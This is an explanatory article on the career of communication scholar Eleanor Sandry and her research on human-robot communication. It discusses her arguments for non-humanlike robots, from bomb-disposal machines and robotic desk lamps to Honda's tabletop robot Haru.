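# Eleanor Sandry: career, research and views on communication with robots

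## Who is Eleanor Sandry, and how did she come to study robots?

Eleanor Sandry is a communication scholar at Curtin University in Perth, Western Australia, who studies how people communicate with robots. She argues chiefly that people can communicate and work well with a robot that doesn't look or behave like a person. She thinks a bomb-disposal robot or a robotic desk lamp can make a good partner, partly because it is so unlike us. She made this case in her book *Robots and Communication* (2015) and has since written about driverless cars, art made with machines, and Haru, an expressive tabletop robot.

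Sandry's interest in robots stems from a more general interest in difference. On the *About Me* page of her website, she says she aims to find ways to recognise and respect "otherness and difference in communication". Otherness here means the difference between communicators that remains however well they come to know each other. In her profile on Zotero, a reference-management site, she adds that she sees communication as more than the transmission of information.

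A social robot is one that designers build to interact with people, or one that people treat as a social partner whatever its designers intended. The second part of that definition matters a good deal for Sandry. One of the two main cases in Sandry's 2015 article on social robots was bomb-disposal machines, which are not built to be companions. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human, as when a driver calls her car stubborn.

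Human-machine communication is the study of machines as partners in communication, not only as channels between people, as telephones are. In *Moving Ahead With Human-Machine Communication*, Fortunati and Edwards (2021) noted that sociologists and anthropologists were contributing to the field alongside communication and media scholars, and wanted more philosophy and politics. Sandry contributes some of the philosophy. In the abstract of a 2018 workshop talk, *Virtuous human-robot assemblages*, she describes her research as drawing on communication theory and the philosophy of technology.

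She has taught in a different discipline, internet studies, which covers how people use the internet and how it changes media and social life. At Curtin, it overlaps heavily with digital and social media. Tama Leaver, a professor of Internet Studies there, runs a unit on how digitisation has changed television, film, music, photography and videogames.

Sandry's position at Curtin has changed recently. In a CV on her website, Sandry (2024) gives her post as Senior Lecturer in Internet Studies. By October 2026, *Our People*, the staff list for Curtin University's School of Media, Creative Arts and Social Inquiry, listed her as an Adjunct Senior Research Fellow. Adjuncts at Australian universities usually hold a research affiliation rather than a salaried teaching post.

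### From natural sciences to communication

Sandry came to the study of communication fairly late, from a technical background. According to her CV, she took an upper second in Natural Sciences at the University of Cambridge in 1991. From October of that year until June 1992, she taught history and philosophy of science there to very small groups of undergraduates. She then left academia and worked in the UK from November 1992 to July 2002 as an IT consultant, systems analyst, designer and developer. In many of these jobs she also wrote the training documents for custom-built systems and taught staff how to use them.

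By January 2003 Sandry was in Perth, coordinating the University of Western Australia (UWA) library's website and training the librarians who wrote for it. In February 2004 she worked freelance, building the website for a successful funding application by the Network for Early European Research. From July 2004 to March 2006 she was an educational technology developer in UWA's arts faculty, where she made simulations for teaching French and German cinema and built online training modules. Sandry says she worked in information technology for "over ten years" before she emigrated, though the dates in her CV show just under ten years of British jobs.

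While she was building online teaching tools, Sandry wrote a master's thesis, "Lectures as landscapes of temporary shared reality", which used communication theory to argue that lectures can be an effective part of university education. The degree, in Communication Studies, was mostly coursework, and UWA awarded it in 2005. She also presented on lectures at a UWA graduate conference that year and at a national higher education conference in 2006, where her paper was titled "Positively speaking – actively listening".

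None of this is about robots, but the thesis fits with Sandry's later work on them, which starts from a similar dissatisfaction with the idea of communication as the delivery of information. If communication were only that, a handout would work as well as a lecture, so anyone defending lectures has to identify something else that happens in the room, which Sandry called a temporary shared reality.

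### Iain M. Banks and the Culture

Sandry came to study robots through reading fiction, she said in *The Human-Robot Relationship*, an episode of the Curtin podcast *The Future Of*. When the host asked for her favourite fictional robot, she named the Culture novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks as her favourite books.

According to the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons (2014), Banks's Culture series began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987 and had eight or nine novels by the time he died in 2013. The novels are set in a far-future society that has eliminated scarcity. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks wrote that this society began with space-dwelling members of seven or eight humanoid species, whose ships and habitats supported one another against the states and companies they had broken away from.

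Humans share this society with machines that, Sandry told the host, are basically in control all the time. She liked that the hyper-intelligent machines still value the humans, often for their intuition and their flexibility in certain situations. She also liked that the machines don't imitate people, and called them startlingly different in how they think, speak and act. The robots in the novels, known as drones, can look nothing like people. Fandom, a site where fans compile guides to fiction, describes drones that resemble a grey or metallic suitcase, and many that show their mood through a coloured field, much as people do with their faces. The human characters get on even with the suitcase-like drones, which have no faces to read.

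On the podcast The Future Of, she recalled that her reaction to reading Banks was "This is the sort of relationship I'm interested in". Humanlike machines attracted her far less. Her taste had not changed by the time of the podcast, when her favourite film was *Interstellar*, in which the robots look nothing like people and users can turn their humour, sarcasm and honesty up or down. When the host chose Baymax and WALL-E, two robots from animated films, she replied that she tends to look for oddities rather than cute robots.

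She also gave practical reasons for "questioning why we need to make robots look like us at all". Convincing humanlike robots are very hard to build. People expect human abilities from them, and may well give up on them when they fall short. She made a related complaint that designers who build voice assistants only for clear speech, probably in an American accent, shut out people who cannot speak and who may need the technology most.

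She told this story years later, in answer to a light question about favourites, so it may not be strong evidence, but it fits the record of her early talks. The first of these to touch on her later field, at a UWA graduate conference in 2006, was about using science fiction to explore the border between the humanities and the sciences. In 2012 she gave a paper in Oxford on communication between humans and machines in *The Player of Games*, one of the Culture novels.

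### The doctorate at UWA

Sandry held an Australian Postgraduate Award, a scholarship for research students, from 2006, and completed her PhD in English, Communication and Cultural Studies at UWA in 2012. In her thesis, "Close encounters with robots: re-evaluating otherness in communication", she worked through a wide range of communication theory by analysing encounters between humans and robots in science, art and science fiction. Her central aim was to examine how otherness and difference, which others had treated as a problem to overcome, can be valuable in communication.

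The titles of her talks suggest, though they are thin evidence, that her interest moved from machines with faces and feelings towards machines that don't resemble people. In 2007 she spoke in Birmingham on face and body in human-robot relations, and at two other meetings on what she called embodied emotional robots. In 2008 she spoke about "radically different technological others" as companion species, a term that the theorist Donna Haraway had used for animals such as dogs that share their lives with people. Another paper that year, at a women's and gender studies conference, dealt with creating "un-gendered others". In 2011 she gave a seminar at Curtin on non-humanoid robots.

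She taught throughout this period. At UWA she tutored in an introductory unit called Human Technology: Debating Communication in 2007 and 2009, and her guest lectures for it included "Self and Other: Humans and Machines". She also tutored in women's studies and in an upper-level communication unit on the importance of story. Her faculty gave her its Dean's Postgraduate Award in 2007 and 2008, and in 2010 her talk on emotion and reason in communication won the prize for best 20-minute paper at her school's graduate conference.

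### Posts at Curtin

Sandry started at Curtin in 2010, two years before she had her doctorate, tutoring and running workshops for Web Communications, an introductory Internet Studies unit. She tutored there again in the first half of 2012. That June she began a two-year Early Career Development Fellowship in the Department of Internet Studies. From August 2013 to January 2014, she was also a research fellow at Curtin's Centre for Culture and Technology. Curtin made her a Lecturer in June 2014 and a Senior Lecturer in December 2018.

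As a lecturer, Sandry coordinated two units, Web Communications, where she had started as a tutor, and Writing on the Web, which is for more advanced students. Neither is about robots. Her teaching drew more directly on her research in Communicating with Robots and Bots, a free online course that she coordinated and that opened on edX in September 2019. According to Curtin University's *New Curtin MOOC explores exciting future world of robots*, the course had four modules over four weeks. It began with the difficulty of defining a robot, then covered chatbots and socialbots, the programs that people talk with online, and some ethical questions about them. The rest of the course covered care robots in the home, robots that share a workspace with people, and autonomous vehicles in public spaces. It was part of a series that Sandry ran with Leaver and three other colleagues.

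The student research she has supervised also extends well beyond robots. One of her PhD students analysed the sociotechnical imaginaries around AI and media, meaning the futures that people collectively picture for a technology and then build towards. Others studied Twitch streamers and their audiences, storytelling across several media, and how communication technology professionals engage with technology. Master's students researched telepresence robots and accessibility, public discussion of brain-machine interfaces, football clubs' digital branding, and what the web means for ceramicists. One honours project involved short documentaries about gaming communities in Perth. Undergraduates have written for her on AI in political communication, European data privacy law and YouTube influencers.

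### Editorial work and awards

Sandry has been on the advisory board of the *Journal of Literature and Science* since 2013. The journal's *About the JLS* (2017) describes a peer-reviewed, open-access journal that appears twice a year, with an advisory board of literature and science scholars from around the world. The journal suits her work, since she reads novels to think about machines, and she had been speaking at the British Society for Literature and Science since 2007. She also worked on the *Cultural Science Journal* in 2018 and 2019 and, as a doctoral student, on the editorial collective of *Limina*.

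Sandry joined the editorial board of the journal *Human-Machine Communication* in 2018, the appointment closest to her research. She had already given papers at specialist meetings on communicating with machines in Fukuoka in 2016 and San Diego in 2017. Both meetings were attached to the annual conference of the International Communication Association, the main international body for communication researchers. The journal's *Editorial Board* page, last updated in September 2025, still lists her at Curtin. Her fellow members come from communication, media studies, human-computer interaction, robotics and philosophy.

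In 2016 Curtin's Faculty of Humanities gave Sandry two prizes for early career researchers, one for book of the year and one for journal article of the year. She does not name the winning works in her CV, but the book was almost certainly *Robots and Communication*, the only one she has published. The article was very probably her 2015 paper on social robots in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, because she lists no other journal article for that year or the next.

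## What does she argue in "Robots and Communication"?

Sandry starts her case for robots that are unlike people by criticizing designers. She thinks most of them assume that communication works because the parties have something in common, so they build robots that look, talk and gesture like people. This means they miss what a robot with an odd body and senses could add to a partnership.

Sandry published this argument in 2015 in the book *Robots and Communication* and in an article about robots at work, *Re-evaluating the form and communication of social robots*. The article deals mainly with bomb-disposal robots and a robotic desk lamp, while the book also covers dogs and robotic art. In both, she uses communication theory to reinterpret other people's experiments, art installations and interviews with soldiers. She ran no experiments of her own for either.

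### Why designers choose humanlike form

The idea of making robots humanlike appeared early in science fiction. Isaac Asimov wrote that people would find it easier to befriend human-shaped robots than specialised machines of unrecognisable shape. The roboticist David Hanson has built talking heads of Albert Einstein and Philip K. Dick, and Hiroshi Ishiguro has built a robot double of himself. At MIT, Cynthia Breazeal copied humans less closely with Kismet, a robot with a cartoonish face that could show six basic emotions. Makers of animal-like robots such as PARO, a robotic baby seal, similarly rely on people's experience of pets.

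To find the assumption behind these designs, Sandry uses Robert Craig's grouping of communication theories into traditions. In the cybernetic tradition, communication is the transmission of information, and anything that garbles the message is noise. In the semiotic tradition, both sides also need a shared code, such as a language, to encode and decode messages. Theorists in the sociopsychological tradition study how communicators influence one another, and those in the sociocultural tradition study how people produce and maintain a shared understanding of the world, including who plays which role.

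A single robot can fit several of these. When ASIMO, a humanoid robot, works as a museum guide, it has to give accurate information (cybernetic) and behave as visitors expect a guide to behave (sociocultural). Breazeal gave Kismet wide eyes and a babbling voice so that visitors would treat it as an infant. They exaggerated their tone of voice, as adults do with small children, which made it easier for the robot to respond correctly. Kismet is a fairly good example of why familiar design can help, since the infant role solved an engineering problem.

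Sandry objects that all these theories, as designers apply them, treat communication as a process that can be perfected. On this view, communication has a correct outcome, and the robot's strangeness can only get in the way.

### From Husserl to Levinas

Sandry traces the assumption to the philosophy of Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. Husserl held that a person understands an unfamiliar body by analogy with a familiar one, a process he called pairing. If the unfamiliar body keeps behaving in a consistent, recognisable way ("harmonious behavior"), this confirms the analogy. A humanlike robot seems designed for this process.

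Husserl never said how alike two bodies must be for one person to recognise another. Sandry takes this problem from the communication theorist Briankle Chang, who asks whether a healthy, white, middle-aged man could recognise someone who differs from him in age, race, sex and health. A roboticist who wants to build a humanlike robot therefore has to decide which humans it should resemble, and the choice may limit where the robot communicates well.

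She also draws on two critics of the commonality view, John Durham Peters and Amit Pinchevski. They argue that treating communication as the removal of difference does a kind of violence to the other person by turning them into a copy of oneself. In *The Potential of Otherness in Robotic Art*, Sandry (2016) admits that violence against robots may seem a lesser worry. She makes the more practical complaint that if designers build only humanoids, people never meet robots with other senses and abilities. In the 2015 article she adds that a robot open to several interpretations might hold people's interest for longer than one with a single obvious role. This is a reasonable guess, but she has no long-term comparison to support it.

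Her alternative comes from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. In what he called the face to face, another person comes close and demands a response, yet cannot be fully understood. Levinas thought this remaining distance was the reason people communicate. He wrote that "a hand or curve of the shoulder" could express as a face does, so the "face" needn't be a literal one.

Levinas reserved such encounters for humans. Sandry deliberately extends them to robots, with some support from other scholars. Christopher Diehm had pointed out that nothing in Levinas's philosophy itself requires the other to be able to reciprocate. Others had argued for including animals, partly from Levinas's own essay about Bobby, a dog he knew as a prisoner of war. In the article, Sandry sets aside the ethics of the encounter and keeps its account of communication, in which a person chooses to respond to the other and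 respects the difference that remains.

### Dogs and robotic art

Sandry discusses dogs in the second chapter of the book, before any machinelike robot. People who work with dogs learn to notice very small nonverbal signs, and the two can do jobs together that neither could do alone. She uses this as evidence that a team can manage without a shared language or similar bodies. The comparison with robots is limited, because dogs have feelings and interests of their own, and people have bred them for thousands of years to get on with humans.

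Her next case is the Autonomous Light Air Vessels, an art installation in which blimp-like robots float in flocks. In the first version, the robots used movement, sounds and lights but no human language. In *ALAVs* (2015), a post on her website, Sandry explains that she uses them to isolate the first moment of a meeting, when a visitor has to pay attention without knowing what the robots' signals mean. People still look for something familiar, and Sandry notes from a video about the installation that they may see the blimps as aliens from science fiction.

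In her 2016 chapter she adds Petit Mal, a wheeled robot that the artist Simon Penny first showed in 1995. It has no face or voice, but it turns its whole body towards an approaching visitor and backs away if the visitor comes close. Sandry reads this behaviour as cautious and polite, and the turning as a "face" in Levinas's sense.

Fish and Bird are two robots shaped like wheelchairs. *Fish-Bird Circle B* (Velonaki, 2004) describes them as characters who fall in love but can't be together because of "technical" difficulties. They communicate with each other and with visitors through movement and text. Sandry uses them to discuss communication beyond the first meeting. In *Chapter 4 Stories and Dances*, another post about the book, she explains that visitors interpret the robots' movements partly through this back story and partly through what Donna Haraway calls a dance of relating, in which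 each party keeps adjusting to the other.

Fish and Bird also show how much familiarity a strange robot may need. Their bodies are nothing like ours, but their story of frustrated love is very human, and it helps visitors know what to look for. Another problem with all the art cases is that people visit galleries partly to see odd things, so someone who enjoys being followed by a robotic wheelchair there may not want one at home.

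### Bomb-disposal robots

The soldiers in Sandry's article worked in Iraq and Afghanistan with PackBots and Talons, tracked robots that an operator steers by radio, usually with something like a video game controller. The robots could do a few things on their own, such as getting upright after a fall, but they had so little autonomy that some definitions would exclude them from social robotics.

Soldiers nevertheless gave the robots names, genders and reputations. One said of a robot called Frankenstein, "He did feel like family". When a robot came back damaged, its team wanted it repaired rather than replaced with a new one of the same model. Repair technicians were more pragmatic. They might say a robot was starting to look alive again, but they were willing to replace it.

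Sandry explains the soldiers' attachment to their robots using what the sociologist Erving Goffman called small behaviours, the glances, gestures and positionings that people constantly produce, intentionally or not. When a robot's camera turns or its arm jerks, perhaps because of a glitch, rough ground or poor radio contact, the soldiers treat the quirk as part of its personality. Knowing one machine's quirks also helps an operator control it more precisely.

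Ian Roderick, who had analysed news reports and US Department of Defense press releases, argued instead that soldiers value these robots because the robots save lives. Sandry accepts that this matters but thinks the soldiers' language also shows anthropomorphism. Both explanations could easily be true, and the interviews can't separate them. She also mentions Reddit threads in which some robots' apparent personality quirks made soldiers like them less.

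Her sources are weaker here than elsewhere. Journalists and manufacturers both have reasons to prefer touching stories, and she relies heavily on a *Washington Post* feature, P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* and a brochure from QinetiQ, which made the Talon.

### The desk lamp

AUR, a robotic desk lamp that Guy Hoffman built at MIT, has a jointed arm and a head that shines in different colours. Sandry writes that Hoffman wanted to avoid humanlike or animal-like interpretations. According to MIT's description of the project, he also wanted the lamp to evoke a personal relationship with its human partner without using humanlike features.

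Hoffman and Breazeal (2009), in *Effects of anticipatory perceptual simulation on practiced human-robot tasks*, reported results from 33 people who worked with the lamp. In each step, the participant went to one of three locations, lifted a small door to find the name of a colour, and used a motion-tracked glove and spoken commands such as "come" and "red" to get the lamp to shine that colour there. Participants repeated one sequence of eight steps ten times, as fast as they could, and then did the same with another sequence.

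For 15 of them, the lamp only reacted to commands. For the other 18, it also predicted the next step from the previous ones and gradually learned to associate places with colours. The more confident the prediction, the less prompting the lamp needed. In a simple three-step pattern, the lamp at first moved only when a person's hand came within about 20 centimetres of a target, but after eight consistent attempts it moved when the hand was 60 centimetres away.

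| Measure | Reactive lamp | Predictive lamp | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time on the task | 1,402 seconds | 1,196 seconds | Yes |
| Share of time the person's hand was idle | 46% | 36% | Yes |
| Fluency of the teamwork (out of 7) | 4.98 | 5.93 | Yes |
| Robot's intelligence (out of 7) | 4.20 | 5.33 | Yes |
| Trust in the robot (out of 7) | 4.90 | 5.42 | No |
| Bond with the robot (out of 7) | 4.17 | 4.37 | No |

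Sandry gives more weight to the participants' comments than to these scores. One wrote that they and the lamp had become good friends and "high-fived mentally" at the end, while another thought of it as possibly an animal. She is especially interested in how the lamp sometimes hesitated when a person moved towards the wrong location, beginning to turn towards the right one before it followed. In the episode she describes, the person noticed, paused and corrected the mistake. She concludes that the person had come to respect the lamp's knowledge of the task, and that such interruptions can be as informative as smooth cooperation.

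The lamp's prediction started a movement that data from its sensors then overrode, so the lamp wasn't doubting anyone. A person can still learn from the signal if the prediction is right. Hoffman and Breazeal warned that a robot with very strong expectations might miss unexpected events, and in that case the person would do better to ignore the signal.

The trust scores fit poorly with Sandry's expectation that trust grows as people and robots work together. Both groups trusted the lamp to some extent, but the version that behaved more like a teammate didn't earn significantly more trust. A single session with 33 people may have been too short or too small to show a difference, and Hoffman and Breazeal suggested that a bond may take longer to form. Sandry's article leaves out their finding that several people who worked with the predictive lamp worried about holding it back, including one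 who wrote "I am obsolete".

The experiment compared two behaviours of one lamp and included no humanlike robot, so it can't show that a lamp makes a better partner than a humanlike robot.

### Tempered anthropomorphism

Sandry calls what the soldiers and the lamp's users were doing tempered anthropomorphism, or tempered zoomorphism if they compared the robot to an animal. They treated the robot as somewhat like a person, which let them find meaning in its movements. But because it was obviously a machine, they kept correcting that impression and didn't lose sight of what it could do that a person couldn't. People do something similar when they name a car and talk to it but still sell it later.

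She thinks people will inevitably make such comparisons with anything that seems a little alive, so designers can only choose whether to encourage them. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) reserve "anthropomorphism" for what users do and use "anthropomimesis" for when developers design humanlike features into a robot. In those terms, Sandry accepts anthropomorphism but wants much less anthropomimesis.

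In *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*, Coeckelbergh (2021) collects several versions of the worry that anthropomorphism misleads people. Joanna Bryson thinks it is misleading to talk about robots as if they were people, since they are tools, and Sherry Turkle argues that robots like PARO offer only the illusion of a relationship.

Sandry answers Bryson well by pointing out that soldiers who called a robot family still sent it towards bombs, so they hadn't confused it with a person when it mattered. She also cites a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues used a robot as the victim. Every participant gave it the highest electric shock, whereas some of Milgram's had refused to go that far with a human.

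Her reply to Turkle is weaker, because people can know that something is a machine and still become too attached to it. Julie Carpenter's research on bomb-disposal teams had prompted concern that soldiers might keep a favourite robot out of danger even when it was the best one for the job. Sandry answers that there was no evidence of this at the time.

The tempering can also fail. A robot known as Sgt. Talon once broke down, and a bomb destroyed the machine that the team sent in its place. One team member suggested that Sgt. Talon "shut down because he knew something bad would happen". He may well have been joking, but an operator who really believed that a robot had foreseen danger might not get the fault fixed. Sandry offers no way of telling whether someone's anthropomorphism is tempered. In *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, Bhatti and Robert ask researchers to separate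 mindless from mindful anthropomorphism and find ways of measuring each. Applying Sandry's idea would require something similar.

The extension of Levinas is harder to defend. Coeckelbergh argues that robots can never be totally other, because people design them, use them and give them meaning. He adds that talk of robots as others can distract from the companies behind them, which may be using them to collect data. He is criticizing what he calls uncritical posthumanism, and some of Sandry's wording comes close to it, as when she writes that machinelike robots bring "absolute alterity" to an interaction. But her idea of tempering requires a robot that is familiar in some ways and strange in others.

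Sandry also sets aside Levinas's ethics. For him, the other person's call is above all a moral demand, but she can't apply this to bomb-disposal robots because she accepts that their "life" is expendable. She is left with the advice to watch the robot closely and not to assume that it senses the world as humans do. This advice is sensible, but it would be just as sensible without Levinas, since a robot that detects chemicals or heat is useful to a team whether or not it has a face in his sense.

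### A later lamp

Researchers at Apple have since built another robotic lamp, and their results both support and complicate Sandry's case. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues filmed the lamp doing six tasks in two ways for *ELEGNT* (2025). In one version it made only the movements the task required. In the other it also tilted its head as if curious, looked back at the user, or danced to music. People recruited inside the company watched the videos and rated the lamp from 0 to 100 on six measures, including engagement, intelligence and willingness to interact with it. The researchers kept 21 complete sets of answers.

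The expressive version averaged 56.16 and the plain one 28.77. The gap was clearest in social tasks such as conversation and playing music. In practical tasks, such as lighting an object for a photograph, the two versions did not differ significantly on engagement, intelligence or willingness to interact. Some viewers found the extra movement distracting in practical tasks, and one wanted the lamp to stick to the angle and the light.

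This supports Sandry's view that a robot without a human body can be socially engaging. It fits less well with her view that designers should avoid reinforcing anthropomorphism, because animators had helped to design the expressive movements, borrowing from human and animal body language, and viewers compared the result to a puppy or a child. Some dismissed the plain lamp as "too machine-like". Human-likeness was one of the six measures, which somewhat raised the expressive version's overall averages, but that version also scored higher on willingness to interact.

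The study does not test Sandry's main claim. Viewers watched videos and never worked with the lamp, so Hu and colleagues could not measure teamwork or whether the lamp's charm would last. They also did not include a humanlike robot for comparison.

### Reception

Robert Craig, whose framework of traditions Sandry uses throughout the book, called it fascinating and insightful in an endorsement on the publisher's page. He said she argued convincingly that communication won't necessarily improve as robots become more like us. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so his praise is better evidence that he liked her use of his framework than that her argument is sound.

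Cate Dowd reviewed the book for the journal *Communication Research and Practice* in 2016. In the extract that the publisher reprints, she says that it explains the overlap between the arts and robotics well and clarifies important terms. She found its discussion of cyborgs brief. That discussion develops from the book's last part, where Sandry argues that the boundaries between humans, animals and machines are blurring but remain meaningful, and considers how unequal members of a team might share responsibility.

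Three years after the book appeared, Hoorn (2018) wrote in *Theory of Robot Communication* that there was no systematic communication theory for robots that people regard as unlike humans. Sandry's book is about such robots, but she didn't try to supply a single system. She calls her analysis "somewhat eclectic" and prefers to look at each robot through several theories in turn.

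## What has she worked on since 2015, and with whom?

Since *Robots and Communication*, Sandry has worked more with people who build robots. Two of her main collaborators, Randy Gomez and Keisuke Nakamura of Honda Research Institute Japan, helped develop Haru, an expressive tabletop robot for research on how people and robots communicate. Haru is an odd match for her because she had defended robots that look nothing like people in her book, while Haru's designers wanted people to anthropomorphise it.

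In *Art, Design and Communication Theory in Creating the Communicative Social Robot 'Haru'* (2021), Sandry, Gomez and Nakamura examined how the team had designed the first prototype, Haru Beta, and suggested how to develop it further. The article contains analysis and plans but no results from users. Sandry's other writing since 2015, much of which she wrote alone, deals with art, play, disability and cars.

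### How Honda's team designed Haru

Haru Beta has two eyes on small screens, with a strip of lights above each that serves as a coloured eyebrow. A grid of lights in its body displays a mouth. The eyes can tilt, rotate and slide in and out of their casings, but the robot stays in one place.

Honda's team used a version of Design Thinking, which usually begins with an Empathize stage, in which designers get to know the likely users. In the Define stage, they state the problem, and then they generate ideas, build a prototype and test it. Haru was to be a platform for many kinds of experiment, and swapping the first two stages let the team set its own problem at the outset. It wanted "an emotive, anthropomorphic tabletop robot" that could hold people's interest over the long term without raising their expectations too high.

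Animators then sketched what such a robot might look like, borrowing from films in which objects have faces and bend in ways real objects can't.

For the Empathize stage, the team showed these sketches to volunteers, called performers. The performers acted out emotions with their faces and bodies, both as themselves and as they imagined Haru would. Coaches and video feedback helped them vary the intensity. Their own expressions helped the team work out how Haru might recognise emotion in people, while their portrayals of Haru guided the design of its eyes, eyebrows, neck and mouth. Sketch artists drew exaggerated versions of the results, and the roboticists simplified these to what a physical machine could do. Finally, the performers commented on the prototype's expressions, though this was not a full user study.

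Sandry and colleagues find that this process favours humanlike expression at nearly every step. Animators bring objects to life by giving them faces, and performers have only human bodies to act with, even when playing a robot. The article compares the method to that of François Delsarte, a French acting teacher who catalogued gestures so that audiences could read them reliably. In terms of the traditions of communication theory, the team treated communication partly as clear coding and partly as persuasion, with the robot's charm persuading people to continue.

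Levinas's philosophy also raises a difficulty. If he was right that nobody can fully understand another, a performer playing Haru can only show a person's idea of Haru. Sandry is more hopeful about the team's observation that Haru's eyes and neck can move rather like a person's hands, arms and shoulders. This kind of expression is like ours but also fundamentally different, because Haru's body is so different.

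The process was probably not the only cause, because the team had included "anthropomorphic" in its definition of the problem before any performer arrived. Another method might have led to much the same robot. Sandry is also gentler here than in her earlier work, and grants that designing for familiarity makes good practical sense. Her two co-authors had helped to design Haru, so the article is better read as advice from inside the project than as an independent assessment.

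### Encounter, story and dance

The article organises its advice with a three-part scheme that Sandry had presented at an Australian conference on human-computer interaction. The conference paper, *Encounter, story and dance* (Sandry, 2018), starts from John McCarthy and Peter Wright's argument that people live with technology as well as using it, so the scheme covers more than the moment when someone gives a machine a command.

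An encounter is any meeting, first or later, in which a person recognises the robot as another communicator. Sandry and colleagues think a robot's difference can hold people's attention as well as attract it. They cite Caudwell and Lacey, who suggested that a home robot should give the impression that "there is more going on than what the user may know". Such a robot might volunteer information or ask for attention, whereas a more compliant one would wait for a question.

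Caudwell and Lacey allowed that this otherness could be "real or simulated", and the difference matters for Sandry's argument. The machinelike robots she defended in 2015 were valuable partly because they could do things that people couldn't. The extra depth Haru seems to have might be mostly simulated. That could still keep people interested, but it wouldn't make Haru a more capable partner.

Story covers the narratives before, during and after an interaction. These include what someone has told the user about Haru's purpose, what bystanders see, and what people later tell their friends. The team was also exploring a story about Haru itself, which the robot could convey by projecting a virtual world onto a nearby surface. The projection would be bright and sharp while Haru was occupied with that world, and would fade and blur when it turned to a person. This seems a neat idea even for someone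 who doesn't care about the story, because the projection shows whether Haru is ready to respond.

Guy Hoffman, who built the robotic desk lamp, had drawn a similar lesson from the commercial failure of the home robots Jibo and Kuri. He identified technical barriers, including repetitive gestures and poor dialogue software, but thought that social robots also needed artists who were good at storytelling and "structured repetition". He was writing in 2019, before large language models made open-ended conversation much easier to provide, so his point about dialogue has dated more than his point about storytelling.

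Dance is the continuous adjustment between the two parties. The article cites Alan Fogel, who argued that information "is created in the process of communication" and doesn't exist in finished form beforehand. It also contrasts Delsarte's catalogue of gestures with the technique of Konstantin Stanislavski, whose actors respond to one another in the moment. On this view, Haru needs to react to a particular person as well as display a recognisable emotion. The signals can also overlap, so if Haru strictly takes turns, it will respond too late to someone who frowns while it is speaking.

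This is probably the most useful part of the scheme and the hardest to build. Sandry and her colleagues explain why a robot should adjust continuously, but they don't propose a technical method for doing so or a way to measure whether a robot is doing it.

### Words, tone and movement

Sandry has long used the phrase "triple audiovisual reality" for what a communicator has to attend to. It appeared in the title of a conference paper she gave in 2011 and extended into a journal article the next year. The phrase comes from Fernando Poyatos, who studied simultaneous interpreting and argued that an interpreter needs more than the speaker's words to translate accurately. Tone of voice and other sounds (paralanguage) also carry meaning, as do movements of the eyes, face and body (kinesics).

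Sandry and colleagues use this to identify what Haru Beta lacked. Its designers had concentrated entirely on kinesics. Some of its signals were plain enough, such as a red downturned mouth with frowning eyes and red eyebrows for anger. Its expressions of shyness and curiosity were more ambiguous, and a person would need context to interpret them. Sandry doesn't regard this as a fault, since ambiguity is normal in human conversation too.

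The team later added a voice interface, which let Haru use words and tone. Poyatos devised his scheme for people, and it has no counterpart to projection onto a wall, so Sandry treats projection as a further channel that a robot can use because it isn't human.

### Kawaii in place of cute

Another suggestion is to think of Haru as "kawaii" rather than cute. English speakers usually translate the Japanese word as "cute", but research cited in the article also associates it with playfulness, an inquisitive attitude and an ability to catch people "off guard". Cute robots attract attention quickly, but Sandry and her co-authors doubt that cuteness alone will hold it for long, and point out that a cute manner may not suit a robot receptionist in a business. Haru could be quirky and surprising without being frightening, since it is small and can't follow anyone.

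They admit that people disagree about what is kawaii, and that the same person's view may change with circumstances. A quirk that delights one user may irritate another. The word is therefore of limited help to designers, because it describes the response they hope for without specifying which behaviour will produce it.

### What the team planned to do with Haru

The first planned scenario was telepresence, in which someone far away communicates through the robot by text or voice. They might control the robot's face and body by choosing "Harumoji", emoji modelled on Haru's expressions. This would be most useful without a video link, but it might also add gesture to a video call, especially a group call. Haru could project the caller's picture or the documents under discussion.

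The difficulty is that Haru would have two roles. It might first get someone's attention as itself, express the caller's feelings during the call, and then become Haru again when the call ended. Sandry and colleagues ask how it could switch gracefully between these roles, and leave the question to experiments.

Telepresence would also let the team test Haru's range of expression before making it autonomous. Robotics researchers often run "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden operator controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. In the Haru tests, participants would know about the operator.

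In the second scenario, Haru would communicate on its own behalf, perhaps as a receptionist, a source of information in a public space, or an assistant or companion at home. It would need a personality that developed over repeated meetings. Users would also want different things from it. Earlier research on a robot receptionist had suggested that some people like to chat with it, while others treat it as an information kiosk.

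For the long-term research, Sandry and her colleagues recommend autoethnography, in which researchers study their own experience and describe it in detail. One reason is that research robots break easily, and with this method the robot stays in the researcher's care. They cite a study in which the researcher described how she changed her goals and values while adapting to a robot lawnmower. Critics object that such findings don't extend to larger populations, and Sandry and her colleagues accept that the findings may serve best as a basis for later observations and interviews.

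That caution seems right, particularly if Sandry were the one living with Haru. She likes oddities, so she may be much more patient with a strange robot than most people. Her notes could still reveal problems that a short laboratory session would miss.

Some of the telepresence work went ahead. Sandry lists two 2021 conference papers with Vasylkiv, Gomez, Nakamura and others, one on a system for operating Haru remotely and the other on automating a telepresence robot's behaviour. Her CV, which runs to 2024, lists no long-term study of her own with Haru, though other members of the project may have run user studies.

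### Why social robots turn out unsocial

Two years after the Haru article, Sandry and Gomez joined Matthew Aylett, who works on speech technology, and Selma Šabanović, who studies human-robot interaction, to explain why commercial social robots disappoint. *Unsocial Robots* (2023) starts from a distinction made by the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama between an independent idea of the self, which they associated with Western culture, and an interdependent one. Sandry and her co-authors argue that the independent idea has led designers to make assistants, companions and carers for one person at a time.

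They say the result is a simulated social life with a single user, which gets in the way of real social contact. They call such machines "robot flunkies, yes-men and pretend friends" and expect them to have little long-term use. They see a better opportunity in robots that mediate between people and help groups work together.

Haru's telepresence role fits this advice well because the robot connects two people. The plan to make Haru a personal assistant or companion at home fits much less well, unless it served the household as a group. The cultural explanation is also incomplete. Japanese companies have sold companion robots too, including Sony's robot dog Aibo, and a product for one buyer is simpler to design and sell than one that has to manage a group. The criticism of the products may still be right even if culture isn't the main cause.

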